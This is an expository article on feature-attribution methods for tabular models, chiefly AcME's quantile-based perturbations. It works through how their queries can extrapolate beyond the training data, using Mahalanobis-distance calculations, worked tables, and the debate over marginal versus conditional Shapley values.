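# Are quantile-based perturbation explanations faithful when they query a model outside its training data?

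## How quantile-based explanations work and why extrapolation is a worry

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, called an attribution, for how much it matters to the model as a whole or to one prediction. Quantile-based perturbation methods do this for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature. They replace one feature at a time with values from across its observed range, run the model on the altered rows, and score the feature by how much the prediction changes. The clearest example is AcME (Accelerated Model-agnostic Explanations), which Dandolo, Masiero and colleagues (2021) designed for decision support systems, where an analyst needs to know quickly why a model flagged a transaction or a machine.

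"Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a function $f$ that takes a list of $p$ features and returns a number, without using the model's internals. For example, $f$ could be a made-up model that predicts an adult's systolic blood pressure from height, weight and age.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of a feature's observed values lie. If the 0.9 quantile of weight is 96 kg, then 90% of the people in the data weigh less than 96 kg. The 0 quantile is the lightest person's weight, and the 1 quantile is the heaviest person's. Quantiles describe the marginal distribution of weight, which is how weight is distributed when one ignores height and age. The conditional distribution is how weight is distributed given the values of the other features, for example among people who are 190 cm tall. The two distributions differ a lot here, because one person in ten in the whole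 data set may weigh less than 55 kg, while there may be nobody that light among those who are 190 cm tall. If features were independent, the two distributions would be the same, and most of the problems with quantile-based explanations would disappear.

### The calculation

AcME starts from a baseline vector, $\mathbf{x}^b$. For a global explanation, one that covers the model as a whole, the baseline holds the mean of every feature: say 172 cm, 73 kg and 44 years. For each feature $j$ the method then builds a matrix with $Q$ rows. Every row is a copy of the baseline except in position $j$, which holds a quantile of feature $j$:

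$$(\mathbf{z}_{j,q})_k = \begin{cases} x_{j,q} & \text{if } k = j \\ \bar{x}_k & \text{if } k \neq j \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ runs over the features, $\bar{x}_k$ is the mean of feature $k$, and $x_{j,q}$ is the quantile of feature $j$ at level $q$. The $Q$ levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each row is one quantile query. The user chooses $Q$; Dandolo and colleagues used 50 in their tests on synthetic data. The model returns a prediction $\hat{y}_{j,q} = f(\mathbf{z}_{j,q})$ for each row, and AcME turns each prediction into what its designers call a standardized effect:

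$$\Delta_{j,q} = \frac{\hat{y}_{j,q} - f(\mathbf{x}^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j)}}\,\bigl(\max(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j) - \min(\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j)\bigr)$$

The numerator is the change from the baseline prediction. Dividing by the standard deviation of the feature's own $Q$ predictions removes the scale, and multiplying by their range puts the size back in, on the reasoning that a feature which spreads the predictions widely matters more to the model. The global score is the average absolute effect:

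$$I_j = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q} |\Delta_{j,q}|$$

Suppose that $Q = 5$, that the model predicts 120 for the baseline person, and that the five queries for weight come out like this:

| Quantile level | Weight in the query (kg) | Predicted blood pressure | Change from baseline | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 114 | −6 | −18 |
| 0.25 | 62 | 118 | −2 | −6 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
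| 0.75 | 83 | 122 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 120 | 126 | 6 | 18 |

The predictions average 120 and their squared deviations average 16, so the standard deviation is 4. The range is 126 − 114 = 12. The method multiplies each change by the range divided by the standard deviation, 12/4 = 3, so the score for weight is (18 + 6 + 0 + 6 + 18)/5 = 9.6. It scores height and age the same way, then ranks the three features by score.

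Since the range and the standard deviation are the same for all of a feature's queries, the score is the average absolute change times the ratio of the range to the standard deviation. With 50 quantiles, that ratio is about 3.4 for a feature whose predictions climb evenly and about 7 for one whose predictions stay flat and then jump at one end. The formula therefore magnifies changes that happen only at the edge of a feature's range, so one odd prediction there can raise the score substantially. If the prediction for the heaviest query in the table rises from 126 to 136 and the other four stay the same, the score rises from 9.6 to 15.3.

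Categorical features have no mean or quantiles, so AcME uses each one's most common value in the baseline and then tries each distinct value in turn. For a classifier, $f$ is the predicted probability of a class, and AcME runs the calculation once per class.

### Explaining a single case

For a local explanation, the baseline vector is the case being explained, so each query is a copy of one real row with one feature altered. The user sees a plot of the predictions, and the scores are used only to sort the features. Each feature has a horizontal line of $Q$ dots, one for each quantile. A dot's position shows the prediction at that quantile, and its colour shows the quantile level. A dashed vertical line marks the original prediction.

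Dandolo and colleagues call this a what-if tool and interpret its output that way. They apply it to Boston Housing, a standard data set of 506 rows for predicting home values in the Boston area. For one row, their random forest (an average over many decision trees) predicted 33.685, in thousands of dollars. The plot had dots below 25 for fewer rooms and dots near 38 or 39 for shorter distances to the city's employment centres. They take this to mean that an otherwise identical house nearer to the jobs could be worth that much more.

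Zaccaria, Dandolo and colleagues (2024), in *AcME-AD*, adapted the method to anomaly detectors, which are models that score how unusual a case is. The quantile queries are the same as in local AcME. The score is new, a weighted sum of four parts:

- the range of the anomaly score over the feature's queries (default weight 0.3)
- where the original score sits within that range (0.2)
- whether any query flips the verdict between normal and anomalous (0.3)
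- how small a shift, in quantile levels, is enough to flip it (0.2)

Half of the default weight thus hangs on whether at least one query crosses the threshold. A single query can settle that.

### Why people use it

AcME is fast because it needs $Q \times p$ predictions for $p$ features and $Q$ quantiles. The number of rows affects only the time it takes to compute the quantiles. AcME is usually compared with KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution to a prediction over many combinations of present and replaced features. By default, KernelSHAP tries 2,048 + 2$p$ combinations for every row it explains. Explaining every row of Boston Housing, which has 13 features, therefore takes more than a million combinations, while AcME with 50 quantiles needs 650 predictions.

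Dandolo and colleagues explained a random forest for the Boston Housing data on a laptop in 0.41 seconds with AcME and 5,640 seconds (94 minutes) with KernelSHAP. For a support vector regression, AcME took 1.6 seconds and KernelSHAP took more than three hours. Much of this gap comes from choosing KernelSHAP as the comparison. TreeSHAP, a variant that exploits the structure of decision trees, took 4.8 seconds for the same random forest. The gap is also smaller when explaining only a few cases. Zaccaria and colleagues explained ten anomalies in a data set with 36 features in 15 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 686 seconds.

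AcME was also faster than SHAP in anomaly detection. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey of methods for explaining predicted machine failures, includes work by Anello and colleagues, who ran AcME on anomaly scores from a roller coaster and a compacting machine. They found it much faster than SHAP, even when SHAP used only 30% of the data.

### The worry

When AcME explains the blood-pressure model's prediction for a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 88 kg, it varies his weight across the quantiles of weight while keeping his height fixed. At the 0.1 quantile, the query describes a man of 190 cm and 55 kg. Each value is ordinary on its own, since plenty of people are 190 cm tall and one in ten weighs 55 kg or less. But together they give a body mass index of about 15, which doctors class as severe thinness, and the training data may contain no one like that.

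Such a query is an out-of-distribution input. Each feature value is ordinary on its own, but the combination lies where training data are absent or very sparse. The model still predicts a blood pressure, because a fitted function has a value everywhere. This prediction is an extrapolation, and since no nearby data constrained it during training, it depends mostly on the learning method. A linear model continues along the same slope, while a decision tree repeats its prediction for the nearest group it formed in training. AcME then gives this prediction the same weight as one for a common build.

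Starting from the average person reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The lightest query in the table, 172 cm and 45 kg, has about the same body mass index as the thin man.

The what-if plot is the part of the explanation most likely to mislead a user. In the Boston example, the queries for distance move a home closer to the employment centres without changing its other features, such as air pollution, the age of the housing and the share of industry. Several of those would normally be different in an inner-city location. The plot does not show which dots resemble real neighbourhoods.

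Dandolo and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They suggest that users can drop the extreme quantiles to make the method more robust to outliers, keeping, for example, the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, though they use the full range in their own paper for simplicity. Trimming does help with outliers in a single feature, but it doesn't exclude the thin man, because his weight of 55 kg is the 0.1 quantile and stays in the range. They even see a possible advantage for small data sets in the fact that quantiles can supply values nobody observed, while permutation only reuses observed ones.

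The AcME paper acknowledges in its conclusion that the method has "no specific strategy for managing the relations among features", since it alters one variable at a time, and calls this a common shortcoming of model-agnostic methods. Three years later, Zaccaria and colleagues still listed feature interactions as future work.

"Relations among features", though, can mean interactions in the model, where the effect of weight on the prediction depends on height, or dependence in the data, where tall people tend to be heavier. Progress on one need not help with the other. For example, a version of AcME that varied height and weight together over a grid would reveal the interaction, but it would still query the model about the man of 190 cm and 55 kg.

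### Older methods that mix values in the same way

The substitution that AcME relies on is much older than AcME, and most research on its dangers concerns related methods. Dandolo and colleagues took inspiration from two of these, partial dependence plots and SHAP.

The closest relative is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced. An ICE curve takes one case, holds all its features but one fixed, and traces the prediction as the remaining feature runs through its observed values. The dots on a local AcME plot are points on such a curve, read off at $Q$ quantiles. Global AcME does the same for an imaginary average case. A partial dependence plot (PDP) averages the ICE curves of all $N$ cases:

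$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S, \mathbf{x}_C^{(i)})$$

Here $x_S$ is the value imposed on the feature of interest, and $\mathbf{x}_C^{(i)}$ holds the observed values of the other features for case $i$. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of the online book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar illustrates the extrapolation problem with height and weight. Computing the curve at 200 cm means assigning that height to everyone, including people who weigh less than 50 kg. The same chapter describes an importance score based on the plot, which is the standard deviation of the curve. AcME's score is similar, but it is computed on a single curve rather than on the average of many.

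Goldstein and colleagues treat every point on an ICE curve as an extrapolation except the one observed combination of feature values. This is stricter than necessary, since it includes points very close to a real case. To show what happens in empty regions, they simulated 1,000 cases with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that were never both positive. The outcome was $10x_1^2$, plus 1 whenever $x_2$ was at least zero, plus a little noise. A random forest fitted to these data had no cases in the quadrant where both features are positive, yet its predictions there rose roughly in proportion to $x_1^2$. This matches the formula behind the simulation, but nothing in the data could have shown that. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a different learning algorithm would probably have extrapolated differently.

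In their example with real data, Goldstein and colleagues fitted a neural network to ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating fell as pH rose, then turned upward again. The data contained no low-alcohol wines in the region of the upturn, and Goldstein and colleagues attributed it to the rising trend among wines higher in alcohol. A local AcME explanation of a low-alcohol wine would query the model in that region at the top quantiles of pH, and would include the upturn in its dots and score like any other change in the prediction.

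Software manuals have since begun to carry similar warnings. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that correlated features lead to "absurd data points". The library can compute partial dependence for tree-based models in two ways, either by running the model on the artificial rows or by following the branches of the trees. The page adds that the two methods should normally give similar results, but are likely to disagree when features are correlated because they treat the improbable rows differently.

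Permutation importance works on the model's error. One measures the error on a data set, shuffles one feature's values across the cases, measures the error again, and takes the increase, averaged over several shuffles. Shuffling leaves the feature's marginal distribution intact, as the lecture slides in SLDS-LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* point out, and breaks its link to everything else. The thin man's weight may land on the tall man's row. The companion slides, SLDS-LMU's *Conditional Feature Importance (CFI)*, give the reason in symbols. Write $x_{-j}$ for all features except $x_j$. If one redraws $x_j$ from its conditional distribution, the joint distribution survives:

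$$P(x_j \mid x_{-j})\,P(x_{-j}) = P(x_j, x_{-j})$$

Shuffling draws $x_j$ from its marginal distribution $P(x_j)$ rather than from $P(x_j \mid x_{-j})$. The resulting product $P(x_j)\,P(x_{-j})$ equals the joint distribution only if $x_j$ is independent of the other features. The same condition applies to the mixture AcME creates when it holds a case fixed and replaces one feature's value with that feature's marginal quantiles.

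KernelSHAP takes a case, picks a random combination of features to keep, and fills in the others with values sampled from the data. After many such combinations, it fits a weighted linear model to the predictions, and the coefficients are the attributions. Dandolo and colleagues give the example of a 24-year-old man who is 185 cm tall and weighs 88 kg. If only his age is kept, one draw produces a 24-year-old woman who is 193 cm tall and weighs 60 kg. They use the example to explain the method and don't discuss how unusual such a woman would be.

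In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee define the attributions through conditional expectations, meaning the model's average prediction given the features one keeps. They then introduce the shortcut of assuming independent features as an optional way to make the computation easier. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that this assumption "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model.

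| Method | Values it keeps | Values it puts in | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcME, global | means of the other features | quantiles of one feature | scaled average change in prediction |
| AcME, local | one case's other features | quantiles of one feature | predictions, and a score for sorting |
| ICE plot | one case's other features | observed values of one feature | a curve of predictions |
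| Partial dependence plot | every case's other features | observed values of one feature | the average curve |
| Permutation importance | every case's other features | shuffled values of one feature | the rise in error |
| KernelSHAP | some of one case's features | sampled values of the rest | average contribution to the prediction |

All six methods combine values that may never have occurred together, so findings about one apply to the others, but only partly. Partial dependence and permutation importance average over every case, which dilutes a few wild predictions, while AcME makes all its queries from a single baseline. With 50 quantiles, the largest observed value of a feature supplies 2% of AcME's queries for that feature. In a shuffle of 506 rows, that value appears once, about a tenth as often, unless several cases share it. Permutation importance also needs the true outcomes because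 it measures error, whereas AcME uses only predictions, so a wild prediction can raise its score whether or not it would have been wrong.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Whether extrapolation makes an AcME score wrong depends on what one wants the score to describe. An explanation is faithful to the function if it correctly describes how the fitted model responds to its inputs, including those outside the training data. It is faithful to learned structure if it describes the part of the model's behaviour that the training data support.

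Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, make nearly the same distinction between understanding a model across its entire input space and understanding it on the data it operates on. They argue that most practical users want the second. They define an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, and they rule out explanations built from synthetic inputs. AcME's quantile queries are synthetic inputs in this sense. Other researchers dispute a rule this strict.

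The dots on the tall man's plot are faithful to the function almost by construction, since they show the blood pressures the model returns. Their faithfulness to the structure the model learned depends on how many of the $Q$ queries fall within the training data and on how the model handles the rest.

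## When a quantile query leaves the training data

How far a quantile query lands from the training data depends on how far it moves its feature and how precisely the other features predict that feature. If the features are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, a short formula combines the two. Real data rarely meet this condition, but the formula gives a sense of scale. It applies textbook statistics to AcME's queries. The result is a calculation rather than an experimental finding, and Dandolo and colleagues do not report it.

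### A distance that allows for correlation

For a single feature, the number of standard deviations from the mean measures how unusual a value is. Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to many features. For example, a plot of height against weight forms a tilted cloud, long in the direction from short and light to tall and heavy, and narrow across it. Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, using the cloud's width in each direction, so a step across the cloud adds much more distance than a step of the same length along it.

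In symbols, the squared distance of an input $\mathbf{x}$ from the mean is

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ holds the feature means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records each feature's variance and how each pair varies together. For jointly normal data, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. That turns a distance into the share of the data lying farther out, a conversion that *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) describes as a way to classify outliers. With two features, the share is simply $e^{-D^2/2}$.

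A global AcME query differs from the mean in one position only. If it moves feature $j$ by $z$ standard deviations, every term in the product vanishes except one:

$$D^2 = z^2 \sigma_j^2 \,(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$. The remaining matrix entry has a plain meaning, which Storror Carter (2026), in *Parameterising Gaussian Graphical Models*, sets out: it is one divided by the variance that feature $j$ still has once the other features are fixed. Write $R_j^2$ for the share of $j$'s variance that the other features predict. The leftover variance is then $\sigma_j^2(1 - R_j^2)$, and the formula becomes

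$$D^2 = \frac{z^2}{1 - R_j^2}$$

The factor $1/(1 - R_j^2)$ is the variance inflation factor, which many statistics packages report as a check for correlated predictors in a regression. It equals 1 when feature $j$ is independent of the other features and grows without limit as they come closer to determining it. An analyst can therefore estimate how far AcME's global queries lie from the centre of the data without running AcME. A common rule of thumb treats a factor of 10 as high. At that value, a query at the 0.9 quantile is only 1.28 standard deviations from the mean of its own feature but about 4 standard deviations from the centre of the data.

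### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

With a correlation of 0.9, each feature accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the other's variance, leaving 19%. A query at the 0.95 quantile has $z = 1.645$, so its squared distance is 1.645²/0.19 = 14.2, and about 0.08% of the data lie farther out. If the features were uncorrelated, the squared distance would be 2.7, and about 26% of the data would lie farther out.

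The same calculation for other quantiles and correlations gives these shares of the data lying farther out than a global query:

| Quantile in the query | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80% | 74% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 33% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 16% | 0.08% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 3% | less than 0.0001% |

How far a query falls from the training data depends more on how strongly the features are related than on how extreme the quantile is. A query at the 0.9 quantile with a correlation of 0.9 is farther away than one at the 0.99 quantile with no correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, most global queries are not unusual.

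AcME spaces its quantile levels evenly, so we can also count the queries that fall outside the ellipse containing 99% of the data. With $Q = 50$ and a correlation of 0.9, ten of the 50 queries for each feature fall outside it, the five lowest and the five highest. With no correlation, only the queries at the smallest and largest observed values can fall outside it.

*A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) uses the same squared distance for a tool very similar to global AcME, the prediction profiler in the statistics program JMP. The profiler sets each numerical feature to its mean, then plots how the prediction changes as one feature moves. Users can also move several features in turn, or ask for the settings that maximize the prediction. In data on diabetes patients, the settings that maximized predicted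 disease progression combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because LDL is part of the total.

Ash and colleagues report that this point had a leverage of 8.62, against a maximum of 0.18 in the training data. For a linear model, leverage rises in step with squared Mahalanobis distance, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves, so the point was roughly seven times as far from the centre as the most outlying patient. That overstates the danger for AcME, which moves one feature at a time, while the optimizer was free to move them all at once. But moving one feature is enough to make a total inconsistent with its components. An average patient whose total cholesterol drops to its lowest quantile, with LDL and HDL left at their means, could be just as impossible.

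### Why local explanations reach further

On a plot of two features, the global queries form a cross centred on the mean. The cross reaches the middle of each side of the plot but not the corners, which are the emptiest places when the features are correlated. Shuffling a feature does put points in the corners. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95. The original points lie close to the diagonal, while some of the shuffled ones land far from it. Local AcME centres its cross on the case being explained, so when that case is near one end of the data, an arm of the cross extends into an empty corner.

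For a local query, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$D^2 = D_{-j}^2 + \frac{(z - m)^2}{1 - R_j^2}$$

The first part, $D_{-j}^2$, is the distance of the case's other features, which the query does not change. In the second part, $m$ is the value of feature $j$ predicted from those other features, measured in standard deviations from that feature's mean. For a global query, $D_{-j}^2 = 0$ and $m = 0$, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

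A case with both features at their 0.95 quantiles, again with a correlation of 0.9, is ordinary, since about 24% of the data lie farther from the mean in Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a query then moves one feature to its 0.05 quantile, 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. Because the other feature is still 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, the expected value of the moved feature is 0.9 × 1.645 = 1.48 standard deviations above its mean, with a conditional standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.19}$ = 0.44. The query is therefore 3.13 below the expected value, or about 7.2 conditional standard deviations. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 54, and under the normal model roughly two cases in a trillion lie farther out.

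Stopping at the 0.1 quantile barely helps, because the query is still 6.3 conditional standard deviations from its expected value. Even a query at the median is 3.4 away. With no correlation, the query at the 0.05 quantile would have been only 1.645 away. Of the 50 queries for this feature, 33 fall outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the data, compared with ten for the global explanation.

This case was near the end of its range, and a case close to the mean would give much the same queries as the global explanation. Averaged over all cases, the squared gap $(z - m)^2$ is $z^2 + R_j^2$, compared with $z^2$ for a global query. At the 0.95 quantile and a correlation of 0.9, this raises the second part of the distance from 14.2 to 18.5 on average. Explaining a case instead of the mean therefore typically increases the distance modestly, and the severe increases occur for cases in the tails.

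People often want explanations for unusual rows, since alerts tend to concern them. Some of these rows already break the correlation between height and weight, such as a man of 190 cm who weighs 55 kg. For him, queries at higher weights move towards the training data rather than away from it. For a row with high values on every feature, nearly every query that lowers a value moves away from the data.

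### Many features

With many independent features, a global query is unusually close to the centre. Each feature of an ordinary row is a little off its mean, and these deviations add up, so a row's squared distance from the centre averages $p$, the number of features. A global query at the 0.95 quantile has a squared distance of 2.7 regardless of $p$. With 20 independent features, fewer than one row in a thousand is that close to the centre.

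*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) cites a calculation showing that, with 100 independent normal features, more than 99% of random draws lie between 8 and 12 standard deviations from the mean. *SCOPED* (2025) describes the same effect as a thin shell around the mean that holds almost all of the probability, even though the density is highest at the mean itself. Correlation doesn't remove the effect. In a Dutch survey with 58 questions on politics and 6,811 respondents, many answers were correlated, yet Vowels found that respondents' distances from the mean were only slightly smaller than independent normal features would give.

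Vowels concludes that points near the mean should count as outliers, which seems right as a description of people. For a fitted model, however, a query near the centre is only mildly unusual, because training data surround it and the model interpolates. In a linear regression, leverage is lowest at the mean, so the model's predictions are most certain there.

High dimensions also make it harder to detect the queries that do break a correlation. Suppose that two of the 20 features have a correlation of 0.9 and the rest are independent. The query at the 0.95 quantile of one of the pair again has a squared distance of 14.2, but the average row now has 20, and about four rows in five lie farther out than the query. A check on total distance would therefore not flag it. But the query is 3.8 conditional standard deviations from the value predicted by the other feature in the pair, and only about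 one row in 6,000 is that far off in either direction. The useful measure for a global query is therefore $|z|/\sqrt{1 - R_j^2}$, read as a number of conditional standard deviations rather than compared with the total distance of ordinary rows.

### Where the calculation fails

Skew is the easiest difficulty to handle. AcME chooses its queries by quantile level, and each level corresponds to a fixed $z$ on a normal scale, whatever the feature's distribution. Borgonovo and colleagues map features to a normal scale in this way. The formulas hold if the mapped features are jointly normal (a dependence model called a Gaussian copula) and the means and correlations are also measured on that scale.

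Raw standard deviations can badly understate how unusual a point is, as the tall, thin man shows. Suppose that height and weight have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 10 cm and 16 kg. People who are 190 cm tall should then weigh about 87 kg on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 kg, so 55 kg would be only 2.3 standard deviations below the average. That implies that one in a hundred people of his height would weigh 55 kg or less, which is far too many. Weight has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so heavy people inflate the standard deviation and make very low weights look more common than they are.

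Skew also moves the baseline. AcME uses the mean, which is not at zero on the normal scale when a feature is skewed. If the logarithm of a feature is normal with a standard deviation of 1, as is roughly true of some incomes and prices, the mean is at the 0.69 quantile. Two such features with a correlation of −0.9 on the normal scale would rarely both be above their medians, but the baseline puts both there. Even before a query changes any feature, the baseline's squared distance from the centre is 5, which is farther out than 92% of the data.

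Clusters are a worse problem for Mahalanobis distance, because it can be zero where there are no data. If a factory machine runs either cold and slow or hot and fast, the average of its records is a medium temperature and speed at which it never runs. By Mahalanobis distance this average is the safest point to query, and every global query starts from it. Ash and colleagues restrict their method to broken correlations and leave gaps between clusters to future work.

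This differs from the better-known observation that nobody is average. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) searched the body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel for men within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean on ten measurements useful for designing clothes. Of these, 1,055 were about average in height, 302 of those were also about average in chest size, and none remained after the tenth measurement. But the average airman is a possible person, with real airmen of every build around him, while the lukewarm machine has no data near it, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing the data.

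For categorical features, the baseline consists of each feature's most common value, and these values may be impossible in combination. In a hospital's records, for example, the most common sex could be male and the most common diagnosis could be a complication of pregnancy.

The quantiles at levels 0 and 1 are the sample's minimum and maximum, so their $z$ depends on the sample. In a normal sample, the largest value lies about 3 standard deviations above the mean with 500 rows and about 3.9 with 10,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the level-1 query for 500 rows is about 7 standard deviations from the centre, about as far out as the local example. A typing error in one row can move the query even further out.

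### How much one extreme query adds to the score

A distant query does harm only if the model's prediction there is odd and the score gives that prediction weight. I derived the weight algebraically from AcME's published formula. Dandolo and colleagues do not state it or the distances, which are also derived.

Suppose that one query out of $Q$ shifts the prediction by $\delta > 0$ and the other $Q - 1$ leave it at the baseline. The average absolute change is $\delta/Q$, and the range of the predictions is $\delta$. Their standard deviation, using the population variance (which divides by $Q$), is $\delta\sqrt{Q-1}/Q$. AcME multiplies the average change by the range over the standard deviation, which gives

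$$I_j = \frac{\delta}{Q} \times \frac{Q}{\sqrt{Q-1}} = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{Q-1}}$$

With 50 quantiles, one stray prediction adds about $\delta/7$ to the score, whereas a plain average of the changes would add $\delta/50$. (Using the sample variance, which divides by $Q - 1$, makes it $\delta/\sqrt{Q}$, almost the same number.) Going from 50 quantiles to 200 cuts a single query's contribution by half, while in an average it would fall by three quarters.

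The formula also raises the score of a steady feature, one whose predictions climb evenly, but by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 7.1 for a feature with one stray prediction. A fair comparison has to account for both increases. Suppose the steady feature moves the prediction by a total of $r$ from its lowest quantile to its highest, with the baseline in the middle. Its score is about $0.87r$. For a feature with one stray prediction to match it, that prediction has to be off by about $6r$, compared with about $13r$ if both scores were plain averages.

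So a single bad extrapolation will seldom push an irrelevant feature past a strong one, though it can easily reorder the weak ones. The trouble is that correlated features seldom produce just one distant query. If $m$ of the $Q$ queries all shift the prediction by $\delta$, the same algebra gives

$$I_j = \delta\sqrt{\frac{m}{Q-m}}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, five global queries at each end fell outside the 99% ellipse. If the five at one end all shift the prediction by $\delta$, the score is $\delta/3$, so a shift of only about $2.6r$ is enough to match the steady feature's score.

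The Boston Housing results of Dandolo and colleagues contain a score of this kind. For their random forest, AcME gave the distance to employment centres more importance than KernelSHAP did. They explain that very low quantiles of distance push the predicted home value very high, which happens for no other feature. The same disagreement appeared with CatBoost, a more accurate model that combines many small decision trees. They treat the extra importance as a difference between the methods and do not check whether the queries fall within the training data. Each low-quantile query places an otherwise average neighbourhood right beside the employment centres. If no real neighbourhood there looks like that, a few extrapolations account for much of the feature's rank.

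## What it means to be faithful where there are no data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should be faithful to the whole fitted function or only to the structure the model learned from its data. They have argued mostly about Shapley values, the quantities that KernelSHAP estimates. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. For a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features' values could become known one at a time.

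Features that have not been added yet can take values from their marginal distribution, or from their conditional distribution given the features already known. AcME moves only one feature at a time, but it also uses marginal values, so most of the arguments about this choice apply to it too.

### The case for explaining the whole function

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as a shortcut. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal ones are the correct definition. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number a program receives for it. A person's weight is correlated with their height, but anyone can change the weight entered into the program without changing the height. Attribution measures how such a change affects the output. This is a causal question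 about the program, so answering it doesn't require knowing the causal relations between features in real people.

Observing a weight and setting one have different consequences. Someone who learns that a man weighs 55 kg should lower their guess of his height, but typing 55 into the weight column doesn't change the height column. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the other inputs should keep their ordinary joint distribution, whatever value one types in. Local AcME follows the same logic but keeps the other inputs at the case's own values. By this reasoning, the man of 190 cm and 55 kg is a valid query, because the explanation is about the program rather than about men.

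A simple test goes with this position: a feature that the function never uses must score zero. Janzing and colleagues show how conditional expectations fail it. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are 0 or 1, each value is equally common, and the two features are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. If $x_2$ joins first, the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 1, because $x_2 = 1$ guarantees that $x_1 = 1$. If $x_2$ joins second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

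$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 0\right] = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

So the unused feature gets half the credit. With marginal expectations, $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so it scores zero and $x_1$ gets the full 1/2.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional Shapley values gave it credit and gave the other features less.

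AcME passes the test, because changing an unused feature leaves every prediction at the baseline. (Strictly, the formula for the standardized effect then divides zero by zero, so one has to set the score to zero by convention.)

The word "conditional" can mislead here, because whether the unused feature $x_2$ gets credit depends on which feature is fixed. Suppose both features are on a standard normal scale with a correlation of 0.9. A version of AcME that set $x_2$ to $z$ and moved $x_1$ to its expected value of $0.9z$ would give $x_2$ 90% of the score of $x_1$. Conditional feature importance instead fixes $x_1$ and redraws $x_2$ from its distribution given $x_1$, so $f$ never changes and $x_2$ scores zero.

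### The case for ignoring empty regions

Now suppose that two features always lie within 1 of each other, so that $|x_1 - x_2| < 1$ for every case, and compare two models:

$$f = x_1 \qquad\qquad g = x_1 + 10\,\max(0,\ |x_1 - x_2| - 1)$$

The extra term in $g$ is zero wherever there are data, so the models make identical predictions on every training case and every test case from the same source. We could not tell them apart with any amount of such data. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, though, $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives 20.

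Suppose that both features are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and that AcME uses five quantiles. The baseline is zero for both features, and the queries give these predictions:

| Value in the query | $f$, moving $x_1$ | $f$, moving $x_2$ | $g$, moving $x_1$ | $g$, moving $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 5 |
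| 3 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 20 |
| **AcME score** | **5.1** | **0** | **26.6** | **23.9** |

AcME scores $x_2$ as irrelevant in $f$ and nearly as important as $x_1$ in $g$. Only the middle row lies within the data. The scores are faithful to the functions, since $g$ responds to $x_2$ and $f$ doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether this difference is worth reporting.

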